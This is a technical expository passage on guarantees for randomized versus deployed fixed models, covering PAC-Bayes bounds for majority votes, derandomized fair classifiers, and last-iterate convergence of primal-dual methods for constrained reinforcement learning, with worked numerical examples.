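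A bound by Masegosa and colleagues does account for how often models err together. When the vote is wrong, two models drawn independently are both wrong with probability at least one quarter, so the vote's error is at most four times the rate at which two drawn models are both wrong. This gives about 2% if errors are independent, but still 10% in the worst case above. The developer also has to estimate the joint error rate from data, and the bound multiplies any uncertainty in that estimate by four, which can make a small uncertainty large. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote*, computed both bounds on nine two-class datasets, and the joint-error bound was higher than the factor-of-two bound on all nine.

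### Drawing one model and keeping it

A "disintegrated" PAC-Bayes bound applies to a single model drawn from the posterior. Catoni proved one in 2007, as did Blanchard and Fleuret. The spam filters illustrate Blanchard and Fleuret's approach. Suppose each of the 20,000 filters has an ordinary error bound that fails with probability 1 in 20,000. On average, at most one of these bounds fails. Even if the failures always occur among the 20 best filters, a random draw from those 20 has at most a 5% chance of picking a filter whose bound fails. For all 20,000 bounds to hold at once with the same 95% confidence, each would have to fail with probability at most 1 in 400,000.

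Rivasplata and colleagues proved a more general theorem for any posterior that a training procedure produces from the data. In the same form as the standard bound, the two guarantees are:

- **Average over the lottery:** *R*(*Q*) ≤ *r*(*Q*) + √((KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(2√*m*/δ)) / (2*m*))
- **One drawn model:** *R*(*h*) ≤ *r*(*h*) + √((ln(*Q*(*h*)/*P*(*h*)) + ln(2√*m*/δ)) / (2*m*))

The second bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over both the training data and the draw of *h*. It replaces the KL divergence with ln(*Q*(*h*)/*P*(*h*)), which compares how likely *h* is under the posterior and the prior. Since the KL divergence is the average of this log ratio over the posterior, the margin for a typical draw is about the same as for the lottery.

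For the spam filters, the margin is exactly the same because *Q*(*h*)/*P*(*h*) is 1,000 for all 20. If the drawn filter misclassified 2.2% of the training messages, its true error is at most 5.0%. For the noisy network with a KL divergence of 200, the log ratio varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 20, so the margin is usually between 9.2 and 11.1 points, compared with 10.2 for the average.

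This is a much better result than Markov's inequality gives, but it has restrictions. The disintegrated bound holds for one training procedure, which the developer must choose in advance, whereas the standard bound holds for all posteriors at once, so a developer can compare many of them and choose the best. The disintegrated bound also covers only one draw, so drawing repeatedly and keeping the best model would require a correction. It doesn't guarantee that every model in the lottery satisfies its bound. With a 5% chance of failure, one of the 20 filters could violate its bound on every possible training set.

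The log ratio also makes training harder, because a developer who tries to minimize the bound is chasing a quantity that changes with each draw. Viallard and colleagues replace it with the Rényi divergence, which depends only on the two distributions:

D_α(*Q*‖*P*) = (1/(α − 1)) ln E[(*Q*(*h*)/*P*(*h*))^α], with *h* drawn from *P* and α > 1.

The resulting bound is usually looser. For the noisy network with α = 2, the divergence is 400 and the margin rises to about 14.4 points. But Viallard and colleagues report that the bound makes training more stable and gives better results on neural networks.

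### Choosing the model

Leblanc and Germain's framework starts from a model that the developer chooses instead of drawing. Let *V* be this model's error rate and *G* the average error rate of the lottery. Let *b* be the lottery's error rate on inputs where the chosen model is wrong, and *a* its error rate on inputs where the chosen model is right. Then *G* = *bV* + *a*(1 − *V*), and so

*V* = (*G* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*).

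Suppose the lottery's error rate is 5%. If a randomly drawn model is wrong 80% of the time when the chosen model is wrong, and 1% of the time otherwise, the chosen model's error rate is (0.05 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or about 5.1%. A majority vote's error rate can be at most twice the lottery's. It reaches that limit when a randomly drawn model is wrong half the time when the vote is wrong, and never wrong otherwise.

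To use the formula, the developer needs lower limits on *a* and *b*. Leblanc and Germain show how to estimate these limits from the training data, but the estimates are valid only if the developer chose the model before seeing that data. For majority votes, they also derive limits from the voters' weights alone, which remain valid however the developer chooses the weights. If three voters have weights of 40%, 30% and 30%, any group with at least half the weight has at least 60%. So *b* is at least 60%, and a 5% upper limit on the lottery's error gives a limit of 8.3% on the vote's error instead of 10%. With weights of 80%, 10% and 10%, the vote's limit is 6.25%.

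The bound is tighter when no group of voters has close to half the weight. After training, Leblanc and Germain adjust the weights to tighten the bound, for example by setting small weights to zero and increasing large ones. This adjustment can also remove the benefit of voting, since a vote with weights of 80%, 10% and 10% always follows the first voter.

They tested the method on 12 datasets against five earlier bounds. For the seven datasets with two classes, the voters were simple rules that compare one feature with a threshold. For the other five, the voters were the 200 decision trees of a random forest. The table gives results for five of the datasets, in percent. The last column shows the lowest error among the earlier methods. The method that achieved it wasn't always the one with the lowest bound.

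| Dataset | Lowest earlier bound | New bound | Test error with new bound | Lowest test error with earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 46.9 | 23.2 | 21.7 | 15.8 |
| Svmguide1 | 17.4 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Pendigits (handwritten digits) | 12.0 | 8.9 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 40.3 | 26.6 | 25.4 | 13.0 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 26.9 | 23.6 | 22.6 | 4.3 |

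The new bound was the lowest on all 12 datasets, and on several it was about half the best earlier bound. But the new method's test error was within one standard deviation of the best on only five. On MNIST, the method that optimized the factor-of-two bound had an 8.0% test error and a 26.9% bound. The new method's bound was about three percentage points lower, but its test error was nearly three times as high.

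Much of this loss comes from choosing a model by its bound. Leblanc and Germain tried different distributions over the weights and reported the one with the lowest bound. Another distribution had a test error of 4.3% on MNIST, but its bound was 31.3%, so they didn't select it. A developer who needs to prove a low error rate might accept the less accurate model, but most users would be better off with the more accurate one.

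### Drawing a whole vote

A 2021 method by Zantedeschi and colleagues draws a full set of voting weights, instead of a single voter, for each prediction. A PAC-Bayes bound then applies directly to the average error of the drawn votes, without the factor of two. Bastian and colleagues build on this method, but they draw the weights once, keep them, and apply a disintegrated bound to the resulting vote.

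On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, the factor-of-two bound was 12.3%, the bound for the random vote was 4.7%, and the bound for one drawn vote was 6.0%. Fixing the vote raised the bound on eight of the nine two-class datasets, by about half a percentage point to nine points. The largest increase was on the smallest dataset, records of 306 surgical patients, where the bound rose from 42.2% to 51.5%. On all nine datasets, the bound for the drawn vote was still well below the factor-of-two bound.

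A low bound didn't always mean a useful classifier. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the drawn vote had a bound of 26.8% and a test error of 24.07% in every run. About 24% of the people in the dataset earn that much, which suggests that the vote predicted the lower income for everyone. An older method had a higher bound, 41.0%, but a lower test error, 16.2%.

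For datasets with more than two classes, the guarantee is weaker than it looks. The method splits the training data in half and produces two votes, and the bound applies to the average of their error rates. On MNIST this bound was 16.0%, only 0.1 points above the bound for the random votes. But if the developer deploys one of the two votes, that vote's error rate could be as high as 32% without violating the bound on the average.

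Neither paper compares drawn votes with Leblanc and Germain's method, but both use seven of the same two-class datasets. Their factor-of-two bounds nearly agree on six of these, so the set-ups are probably similar. The bound for a drawn vote is lower than Leblanc and Germain's on four of the seven datasets and higher on three, sometimes by a wide margin. On a dataset of phishing websites, the bound is 15.3% for the drawn vote and 24.9% for Leblanc and Germain's method, while on Adult the bounds are 26.8% and 23.2%.

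### Errors within a group

Even a bound for one fixed model limits only its average error over new cases from the training distribution. If 5% of messages are in Welsh, a spam filter with a 5% error rate could misclassify every Welsh message and no others. The developer can compute a separate bound for Welsh, but with only 500 Welsh messages among the 10,000, the margin grows from 2.8 to 11.7 points.

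The bound also stops applying if the mix of messages changes. If the share of Welsh messages rises to 20%, the same filter's error rate rises to 20%. A majority vote would still err at most twice as often as the lottery, because that inequality holds for each message separately, but the lottery's error rate might no longer be below 5%.

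## Fair classifiers that exist only as mixtures

A developer could protect the Welsh speakers by requiring the spam filter to make errors at about the same rate in every language. This is a group fairness rule, which requires some rate to be equal across groups, within a tolerance. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, study two well-known versions. Demographic parity requires a classifier to accept the same share of every group. A lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and at random in another, and a lender who predicted repayment perfectly would violate it whenever groups repay at different rates. Equalized odds avoids both problems by requiring the lender to accept the same share of each group's applicants who would repay, and the same share of each group's applicants who would default.

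Both versions aim for few errors while limiting several averages, so the best solution may be a mixture. Cotter and colleagues wrote in 2019 that every algorithm they knew of with theoretical guarantees for such limits produced a randomized classifier.

### Two fair options, each wrong half the time

Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, give a small example in which randomness makes a fair classifier more accurate. Their probabilities could describe a lender with 800 applicants from the north and south of a city:

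| Applicants | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| North, with savings | 300 | 100 |
| South, with savings | 100 | 100 |
| South, without savings | 0 | 200 |

The lender knows only where applicants live and whether they have savings. A fixed classifier therefore has to accept all 400 northerners or none. Demographic parity then requires the same decision for all the southerners. Accepting everyone leads to 400 bad loans, and accepting nobody turns away 400 people who would have repaid, so either choice is wrong about half of the applicants.

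A randomized classifier can toss a coin for each northerner, accept every southerner with savings and reject the other southerners. On average, it accepts half of each group and makes 200 errors in the north (150 good borrowers rejected and 50 bad ones accepted) and 100 in the south, so its error rate is 300/800, or 3/8.

This classifier is an even mixture of two fixed models that differ only in how they treat northerners. The lenient model accepts every northerner and misclassifies 25% of all applicants. The strict model rejects every northerner and misclassifies 50%. Both accept half of the southerners, so under each model the two groups' acceptance rates differ by 50 percentage points, but in opposite directions, and the gaps cancel out in the average. If the lender tosses the coin once and uses the chosen model for everyone, the acceptance rate will be 50 points lower for southerners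 under the lenient model or for northerners under the strict one.

Agarwal and Deshpande prove that the most accurate classifier with equal acceptance rates ranks the people in each group by their probability of repaying and accepts the same top share of each group. It needs randomness, if at all, only for people whose probability is exactly at their group's cutoff. If the lender also knew something that varied between northerners, such as the exact time of each application, a fixed rule could use it to divide them instead, as in the theorem by Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz.

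The best possible classifier therefore needs little randomness when people differ in many ways. But this result assumes that the lender knows everyone's true probabilities and can use any rule, including one that treats the groups differently. In practice, developers learn from limited data and restrict themselves to one type of model, such as small decision trees. A mixture may do much better than any single model of that type.

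### A game between errors and penalties

Agarwal and colleagues' method turns fair learning into a series of ordinary training problems, which is why they call it a reduction. It looks for a mixture *Q* and a set of penalties λ that balance each other in the formula

*L*(*Q*, λ) = err(*Q*) + Σₖ λₖ(*v*ₖ(*Q*) − *c*ₖ).

Here err(*Q*) is the mixture's average error rate on the training data, *v*ₖ(*Q*) measures a difference between groups, and *c*ₖ is the largest difference that rule *k* allows. The penalties, also known as Lagrange multipliers, can't be negative and add up to at most a fixed budget *B*. A learner tries to make *L* small by choosing classifiers, and an opponent tries to make it large by choosing penalties. Each round of the game has four steps:

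1. The algorithm converts the current penalties into costs. Accepting someone from a group with too many acceptances costs extra, and accepting someone from a group with too few costs less.
2. An ordinary training algorithm finds the classifier with the lowest total cost.
3. The algorithm measures how far this classifier breaks each fairness rule and shifts the penalties towards the rules it breaks most.
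4. The classifier joins the list, and the game ends once neither side could gain more than a small amount by departing from its average play.

The output is a mixture that gives equal weight to every round.

For the lender, suppose the penalty adds *c* errors for each northerner accepted and subtracts *c* for each southerner accepted. Accepting all the northerners then counts as 100 + 400*c* errors, and rejecting them all counts as 300. The learner accepts them if *c* is below one half and rejects them if it is above. For *c* in a wide range around one half, the learner accepts only southerners who have savings.

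While *c* is small, the learner therefore chooses the lenient model. This model favors the north, so *c* rises. Once *c* passes one half, the learner switches to the strict model, which favors the south, and *c* falls again. The penalty settles near one half, and the learner keeps alternating, choosing each model in about half of the later rounds. The average approaches the mixture with an error rate of 3/8, but none of these rounds produces a fair classifier.

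### Who and what the guarantee averages over

For most common types of classifier, the guarantee for demographic parity has two parts. With high probability over the training data, the mixture's error rate exceeds that of the best fair mixture by at most an amount that shrinks like 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples. For every group *a*, the mixture also satisfies

|E[*h*(*X*) | group *a*] − E[*h*(*X*)]| ≤ Õ(1/√*n*ₐ),

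where *h*(*X*) is 1 if the classifier accepts a person and 0 if it doesn't, and *n*ₐ is the number of training examples from the group. The Õ hides constants and logarithms. A group with a hundredth of the data gets a margin about ten times as wide.

Agarwal and colleagues state that the expectations are over both new people and the classifier *h* drawn from the mixture. The high-probability guarantee therefore covers only the average, as in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, and the lender still has zero chance of drawing a fair classifier.

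In *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026) extend the game to more than two outcomes and let the developer impose demographic parity and equalized odds together. Their method also produces a mixture, and their theorem applies to that mixture. With five outcomes and two groups, they write demographic parity as 20 inequalities, compared with four when there is only one rate to equalize. Each added inequality that restricts the choice of model makes it less likely that a single model satisfies them all.

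### Picking one classifier from the game

Agarwal and colleagues recognize that a developer may prefer a fixed classifier, even if it is somewhat less accurate or less fair. They suggest training a classifier for each of many penalty values and keeping the one that best balances accuracy and fairness.

This can fail badly for the lender, because every value of *c* below one half gives a model that favors the north by at least 50 points, and every value above one half gives a model that favors the south by at least 50 points. At exactly one half, the lenient and strict models tie. The search can't find the two fair options, accepting everyone or accepting nobody, because some other model always has a lower cost.

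The search did better when Agarwal and colleagues tested it on real datasets about income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. It sometimes failed to reach the smallest gaps on the training data, but on new data it performed much like the mixture. The search is practical only with a few groups and rules. With four groups, it would have to cover three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which would take too much computation.

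Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, offer fixed versions of two methods for problems with several outcomes. One method trains through a similar game, and its guarantee covers the average of the classifiers from all rounds. To get a fixed classifier, the developer holds the penalties at their average values and trains once more. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may reduce accuracy or mildly violate the fairness rules. For the lender, the violation would be large, because the lenient and strict models have the same total loss at a penalty of one half, so retraining returns a model with a 50-point gap.

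Zhang and colleagues' other method adjusts the predictions of an existing model. Each outcome gets a score that combines its predicted probability with the fairness penalties, and the classifier picks an outcome with probability proportional to e^(score/τ). When τ is small, the classifier almost always picks the highest-scoring outcome, so Zhang and colleagues consider it nearly deterministic. The developer can make it fully deterministic by always choosing the highest-scoring outcome.

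That is reasonable if near-ties are rare. But if the lender used a version of this method that considers where people live, the northerners' scores for acceptance and rejection would be almost equal. Their chance of acceptance would stay near one half however small τ was, and always choosing the higher score would accept or reject all 400 together.

A small τ also weakens the fairness guarantee. The bound on lost accuracy includes τ times the logarithm of the number of outcomes, which shrinks with τ, but the bound on unfairness includes a sampling error divided by τ. With 100,000 training examples, a 5% chance of failure and τ = 0.01, that term is about 55 percentage points before any constant factors. The classifier may be much fairer than this, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

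### Replacing the coin with a hash

Another approach is to replace the mixture's randomness with a fixed rule based on its probabilities. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the mixture accepts someone with data *x*. The standard rule accepts everyone for whom *f*(*x*) is above one half. Cotter and colleagues point out that this can change group rates drastically. If *f*(*x*) is 0.51 for everyone, the mixture rejects 49% of people, while the fixed rule rejects nobody.

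Their alternative is hashing, the remedy they also consider for the spam filter. The hash function *h* gives each input, or each cluster of inputs, a random-looking whole number from 1 to *k*, and the fixed classifier accepts *x* if

*f*(*x*) ≥ (2*h*(*x*) − 1)/(2*k*).

In effect, each input has its own permanent threshold between 0 and 1. If the lender hashes application numbers, a northerner with a 50% chance of a loan gets one when her threshold is at most 0.5, but she gets a new threshold if she applies again under a new number.

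The proof requires the hash function to come from a family in which any two inputs have independent thresholds. The variance of the acceptance rate is then easy to calculate, because the inputs' separate variances add up. Wu and colleagues simplify Cotter and colleagues' bound to

variance ≤ (largest cluster's share of people) × E[*f*(*X*)(1 − *f*(*X*))] + 1/*k*.

With 400 northerners, each with a 50% chance and a separate application number, and *k* very large, the variance is at most 0.25/400, which gives a standard deviation of at most 2.5 points around the mixture's 50%. Under Cotter and colleagues' bound, the rate is within about 11 points of 50% with 95% probability over the choice of hash function. For 400,000 northerners, the margin is about 0.35 points. This is a high-probability guarantee for the one fixed classifier that the lender will use. If the lender wants to preserve *m*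 rates at once, the margin grows by a factor of √*m*.

Hashing doesn't help if the lender hashes only location and savings, because every northerner then gets the same threshold. Cotter and colleagues prove that any fixed classifier must change some rate by at least the share of people with identical data times the smaller of *f*(*x*) and 1 − *f*(*x*). Among the northerners, that is 100% times one half, or 50 percentage points.

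They also propose "variable binning" for mixtures of a few classifiers. It divides the inputs into slices and gives each classifier a share of every slice proportional to its probability in the mixture. This needs fewer pieces than hashing, so similar inputs more often go to the same classifier.

Cotter and colleagues tested these methods on six datasets. In one task, a classifier had to detect positive cases almost equally well in a protected group and in the whole population, at four different false positive rates. This required 24 constraints, but the mixtures contained only three to five classifiers. In the other task, a model that predicted a number had to give the protected group nearly the same spread of predictions as the whole population. In that task, averaging replaces the one-half threshold. The table shows how far each fixed version moved the fairness measure from the mixture's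 on test data, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Detection: one-half threshold | Detection: hashing | Detection: variable binning | Spread: averaging | Spread: hashing | Spread: variable binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime in US communities | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Law school | 11 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Adult (income) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
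| Wikipedia comments | 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 18 |
| Business listings | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

In the detection task, hashing changed the measure by at most 3 points, while the one-half threshold changed it by 11 on the law school data. On the same data, hashing stayed much closer to the mixture than the best single classifier from training did. But the constraints allowed a difference of only 1 point between the protected group and the population, so a 3-point change can violate a constraint that the mixture satisfied.

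Cotter and colleagues describe variable binning and hashing as comparable on most datasets in the second task. That is accurate for prediction error, but variable binning changed the fairness measure more than hashing did on all six datasets. Variable binning used only 25 slices, which may be too few to preserve a whole distribution of predictions.

### Similar people, opposite decisions

Hashing protects group rates by giving similar people unrelated thresholds, which conflicts with metric fairness, the requirement that similar individuals get similar chances. Wu and colleagues measure how different two people are by a distance *d*(*x*, *x*′) between 0 and 1. A lottery is metric-fair if, for every pair,

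|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ α*d*(*x*, *x*′) + β,

where α is at least 1 and β is an extra allowance that should be close to zero. With α = 1 and β = 0, the chances of two people at a distance of 0.01 can differ by at most one percentage point.

Wu and colleagues prove that hashing can be almost as unfair as possible in this sense. They construct a group of very similar people, half with chances just above 50% and half just below. The lottery is metric-fair with α = 1 and β = 0. After hashing, any two of these people get opposite decisions with a probability of about one half, just as they would if the developer had assigned every decision at random.

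A much simpler method preserves metric fairness perfectly. The developer draws a single threshold *r* between 0 and 1 and accepts everyone whose chance is at least *r*. Two people get opposite decisions only if *r* falls between their chances, which happens with probability |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)|.

But group rates can then vary widely. If everyone has a 50% chance, the single threshold accepts everyone or nobody. In the lender's case, it accepts all the northerners if *r* is at most one half and none otherwise, so the lender always ends up with either the lenient model or the strict one.

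The claim that this method preserves fairness also depends on how Wu and colleagues define fairness for a family of fixed classifiers. They require

E[|*f̂*(*x*) − *f̂*(*x*′)|] ≤ α*d*(*x*, *x*′) + β,

where the expectation is over the draw of the fixed classifier *f̂* from the family. This is a guarantee in expectation, like the one for group fairness. If the developer draws *r* = 0.5, the classifier rejects everyone with a chance of 0.499 and accepts everyone with 0.501, permanently. Each such pair was unlikely to end up on opposite sides of the threshold, but whether that makes the result fair to the person who lost depends on whether past chances still count.

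### Hashing similar people together

Wu and colleagues propose a compromise based on locality-sensitive hashing. This kind of hash puts two inputs in different buckets with probability equal to their distance, so similar people usually share a bucket. A second hash then gives each bucket its own threshold.

Suppose *f*(*x*) is no larger than *f*(*x*′). If the two people share a bucket, they get opposite decisions with probability *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*), as with a single threshold. If they are in different buckets, which happens with probability *d*(*x*, *x*′), their thresholds are independent and the probability of opposite decisions is higher by 2*f*(*x*)(1 − *f*(*x*′)). This increase is at most one half. The method therefore raises α by at most one half, and β by a small amount that depends on how finely the thresholds vary.

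The effect on group rates depends on how much people differ. When everyone's chance of acceptance is about one half, two people's decisions are correlated only if they share a bucket, so the variance of the acceptance rate is about (1 − d)/4, where d is the average distance between people. The table compares the three methods for 400 people with chances close to one half and an average distance of 0.9. The similar pair have chances of 0.50 and 0.51 and a distance of 0.01.

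| Method | Chance that the similar pair get opposite decisions | Standard deviation of the acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| A separate hash for each person | 50% | 2.5 points |
| Locality-sensitive hashing | 1.5% | 16 points |
| A single threshold | 1% | 50 points |

If the average distance is 0.5 instead, the standard deviation for locality-sensitive hashing rises to 35 points. The compromise therefore protects group rates only if most people are very unlike each other. It also needs a similarity measure with a suitable hash, which not all measures have. The measure doesn't have to use the same information as the predictions, so the developer can leave out facts that shouldn't affect how similar two people are judged to be.

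Wu and colleagues also prove a high-probability guarantee for the fixed classifier that the developer draws, but it covers only most similar pairs. In their example, the original lottery is metric-fair with α = 1 and β = 0. With a probability of at least 75% over the draw, the classifier gives the same decision to at least 76% of pairs within a distance of 0.05. Up to 24% of these pairs may still get opposite decisions, and that share may be higher in up to one draw in four.

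### Why no fixed classifier can be metric-fair

Wu and colleagues prove that, whatever the value of α, a finite family of fixed classifiers can be metric-fair only if β is at least one divided by the size of the family, unless each classifier gives everyone the same answer. A single deployed model is a family of size one, so if it accepts some inputs and rejects others, β must be at least 1. Every classifier satisfies the definition when β is 1, because two yes-or-no decisions can't differ by more than 1, so no such model is metric-fair in any useful sense.

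The result assumes that the set of inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and that the distance *d* approaches zero as two points come together. For a single classifier, we can prove the result directly. We start with one accepted input and one rejected input, and look at the point halfway between them. Whichever decision the classifier makes there, one half of the line has opposite decisions at its ends. We keep that half and repeat. After 20 steps, the ends are about a millionth of the original distance apart, but their decisions still differ by 1. However large α is, α*d* eventually becomes negligible, so β must be at least 1.

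This result does not always apply to data with gaps. If an exam gives only whole marks from 0 to 10, and scores one mark apart are at distance 0.1, a pass mark of 6 satisfies the definition with α = 10 and β = 0. But an α this large allows opposite decisions for people one mark apart, and finer marks would require a larger α.

Group fairness is easier to preserve than metric fairness because it compares only a few averages over many people. A fixed classifier can make an arbitrary decision about each person, but these mostly cancel out in the group's rate. Metric fairness compares every pair of people, so violations for different pairs can't cancel out. A lottery can satisfy it by changing people's chances gradually, but a fixed classifier has only two possible answers and must switch between them somewhere.

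The sudden switch also gives people a reason to manipulate their data. Under a fixed rule, an applicant close to the boundary can turn a certain rejection into a certain loan by slightly overstating her income, whereas under a metric-fair lottery with β = 0, the same lie can improve her chance only slightly.

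## Safety constraints met only on average during training

The lender's training game kept switching between two unfair models while their average approached a fair mixture. Many methods for training an agent under a safety limit use a similar game, with a policy in place of the classifier and a penalty for unsafe behavior. Training can then swing between risky and cautious policies, and the developer usually deploys the last one.

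The standard model of this problem is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, which brings a reward and a cost and leads to a new state. The probabilities of the new states depend only on the current state and action. A policy π sets the probability of each action in each state. If *R*(π) is the expected total reward, *C*(π) the expected total cost and *d* the limit, the task is to

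maximize *R*(π) subject to *C*(π) ≤ *d*.

Most large-scale methods work with the Lagrangian

*L*(π, λ) = *R*(π) − λ(*C*(π) − *d*),

where the multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost and can't be negative. Each round improves the policy at the current price and then changes the price to max(0, λ + α(*C*(π) − *d*)), where α is a step size. The multiplier rises when the policy breaks the limit and falls when the policy has cost to spare.

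One well-chosen penalty weight can't replace this process, just as one combined score couldn't replace the two rules for models A and B. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn against the "scalarization fallacy" of assuming that one weight is enough.

### Why training cycles

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use a toy example with one prompt and two possible answers. The risky answer earns a reward of 1 and the safe answer earns 0, and the limit allows the risky answer at most 30% of the time. If *p* is the probability of the risky answer, the Lagrangian is *p* − λ(*p* − 0.3). (Their version also penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point.)

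The solution is *p* = 0.3 and λ = 1. At that price the penalty cancels the reward, so changing *p* makes no difference, and at that *p* the price stays where it is. From any other starting point, the standard method updates both numbers at once:

*p* ← *p* + α(1 − λ) and λ ← λ + α(*p* − 0.3).

The table starts from a policy that is slightly too risky and uses α = 1.

| Step | Chance of the risky answer | Multiplier |
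|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 34% | 1.04 |
| 2 | 30% | 1.08 |
| 3 | 22% | 1.08 |
| 4 | 14% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.84 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.68 |
| 7 | 62% | 0.68 |
| 8 | 94% | 1.00 |

By the time the policy's chance of giving the risky answer is back at 30%, the penalty weight is above 1, so that chance keeps falling. The cautious policies then push the penalty weight below 1, the risky answer becomes worthwhile again, and the next swing is wider.

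Apart from constants, this Lagrangian is bilinear, so it is linear in each variable when the other is fixed. Let *x* = *p* − 0.3 and *y* = λ − 1. Each update multiplies the pair (*x*, *y*) by a matrix with eigenvalues 1 ± *i*α. The imaginary part rotates the pair around the solution, and because the eigenvalues have magnitude √(1 + α²), which is greater than 1, each step also moves the pair farther away. For larger bilinear problems, Li and colleagues give the eigenvalues as 1 ± *i*ασ, where σ is a singular value of the matrix that links the two sides. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. With α = 0.1, a cycle takes about 63 steps instead of 8 and multiplies the distance from the solution by about 1.37 instead of 16.

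Yet the average chance of the risky answer over steps 0 to 7 is exactly 30%. Each update changes the multiplier by α times the violation, so the violations sum to the multiplier's total change divided by α. Here the multiplier ends where it began, so they sum to zero. If the multiplier stays within fixed bounds, the average violation over *T* steps shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*, however much the policy swings.

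Classical guarantees for these methods cover the average performance of the policies from training, or a mixture that picks one of those policies at random. A developer who stops at step 4 gets a model that gives the risky answer 14% of the time, and one who stops at step 8 gets a model that gives it 94% of the time. In this example, the developer could instead deploy the average, a single model that gives the risky answer 30% of the time. With many states, the right average weights each policy by how often it reaches each state. This is manageable for a small table of probabilities but not for a large neural network.

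### Violations that cancel out

The average in the table hides three policies that exceed the limit, by 4, 4 and 32 percentage points. Three others are below it by 8, 16 and 16 points, and the two sums are equal. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, study this "error cancellation" by comparing two totals over *K* episodes of training:

- **Weak regret:** Σ (*C*(π*ₖ*) − *d*), which adds up violations with their sign
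- **Strong regret:** Σ max(0, *C*(π*ₖ*) − *d*), which counts only the episodes that break the limit

For steps 0 to 7, the weak regret is zero and the strong regret is 0.40. Lost reward has matching totals, and its weak regret can also cancel to zero. Suppose training alternates between models A and B. A's unsafe rate is 10 points above the limit, and its task completion rate is 25 points above that of the best lottery that meets the limit. B's rates are below by the same amounts. Both weak regrets are then zero after any even number of episodes, although every second episode breaks the safety rule.

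That may be harmless in a simulator. But when a vehicle learns on a real track, driving too carefully in one episode doesn't make up for hitting a wall in another.

The standard method's weak regret grows roughly like √*K*, but we can infer little from this about how many episodes are unsafe. But if the strong regret is at most *S*, then at most *S*/ε episodes can exceed the safety limit by ε or more, by the same reasoning as in Markov's inequality. If *S* grows more slowly than *K*, the share of such episodes approaches zero.

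### Guarantees for the last policy

A last-iterate guarantee bounds the reward and cost of the final policy, so errors can't cancel out in an average over training. Ding and colleagues proved such guarantees for two methods when the environment is known and there is one constraint. Like this section's other theorems about cycling methods, theirs assume Slater's condition, that some policy meets every limit with room to spare.

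Their regularized method damps the cycle by adding two terms to the Lagrangian, each multiplied by τ: the policy's entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, and λ²/2. The λ²/2 term makes the multiplier shrink slightly at every step. But the extra terms also move the solution. In the toy example, the multiplier stops changing when *p* − 0.3 = τλ, so the solution exceeds the limit by τλ. With τ = 0.05, the model gives the risky answer about 35% of the time.

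A smaller τ reduces this error but damps the cycle more slowly. Ding and colleagues prove that the last policy comes within ε of the best reward and within ε of the limit after roughly 1/ε⁶ steps. They also show that training with a stricter limit can remove the violation. In the toy example with τ = 0.05, training with a limit of 24% produces a policy that gives the risky answer about 29% of the time.

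Their optimistic method updates the policy and the multiplier, each using a prediction of the other's next value. A simple version replaces the current gradient *g*ₜ with 2*g*ₜ − *g*ₜ₋₁, which is what the next gradient would be if the latest change repeated. In the toy example with α = 0.3, ordinary updates increase the distance from the solution by about 4% per step, while optimistic updates eventually reduce it by about 5% per step. Optimistic updates still spiral outward if α is above about 0.58.

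With a small enough step size, the optimistic method gets within ε after a number of iterations that grows only like log²(1/ε). The constant depends on the problem and may be large. The proof also assumes that all optimal policies visit the states equally often, and that an episode can start in any state.

In Ding and colleagues' simulation, the ordinary method ended with a policy that broke the constraint. Both new methods met it, though the regularized one earned slightly less reward. An existing method that controls the multiplier more smoothly also avoided oscillation, but its reward was far below the best.

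Müller and colleagues extended the regularized method to several constraints and to an unknown environment that the agent must explore. They proved that, with high probability, the strong regret grows no faster than *K*^0.93 when the states and actions are few enough to list. This was the first such bound for an efficient method of this type. Under this bound, most episodes in a long enough run are close to safe. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee that every episode will be safe, because the agent may have to try an action to learn that it is unsafe.

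Müller and colleagues tested the regularized method on random problems with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which reward and safety conflicted. The ordinary method kept breaking the safety limit, while the regularized method's swings died down. Changing the ordinary method's learning rate made it cycle faster or slower but didn't make the swings smaller. The settings from the proof would have needed too many episodes to show a benefit, so they tuned the settings by trial instead.

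In September 2026, Tran and colleagues lowered the theoretical bound on the number of episodes needed to bring the last policy within ε. In an unknown environment with few states, their bound is about 1/ε⁶, while Müller and colleagues' analysis implies about 1/ε¹⁴. Halving the error thus multiplies the bound by 64 instead of about 16,000. Both analyses cap the multiplier, but Müller and colleagues have to raise the cap as ε shrinks and make τ proportional to ε² to compensate. Tran and colleagues show that a fixed cap is enough, and that the violation at the regularized solution is then τλ, as in the toy example. So τ can be proportional to ε, which damps the cycle much faster.

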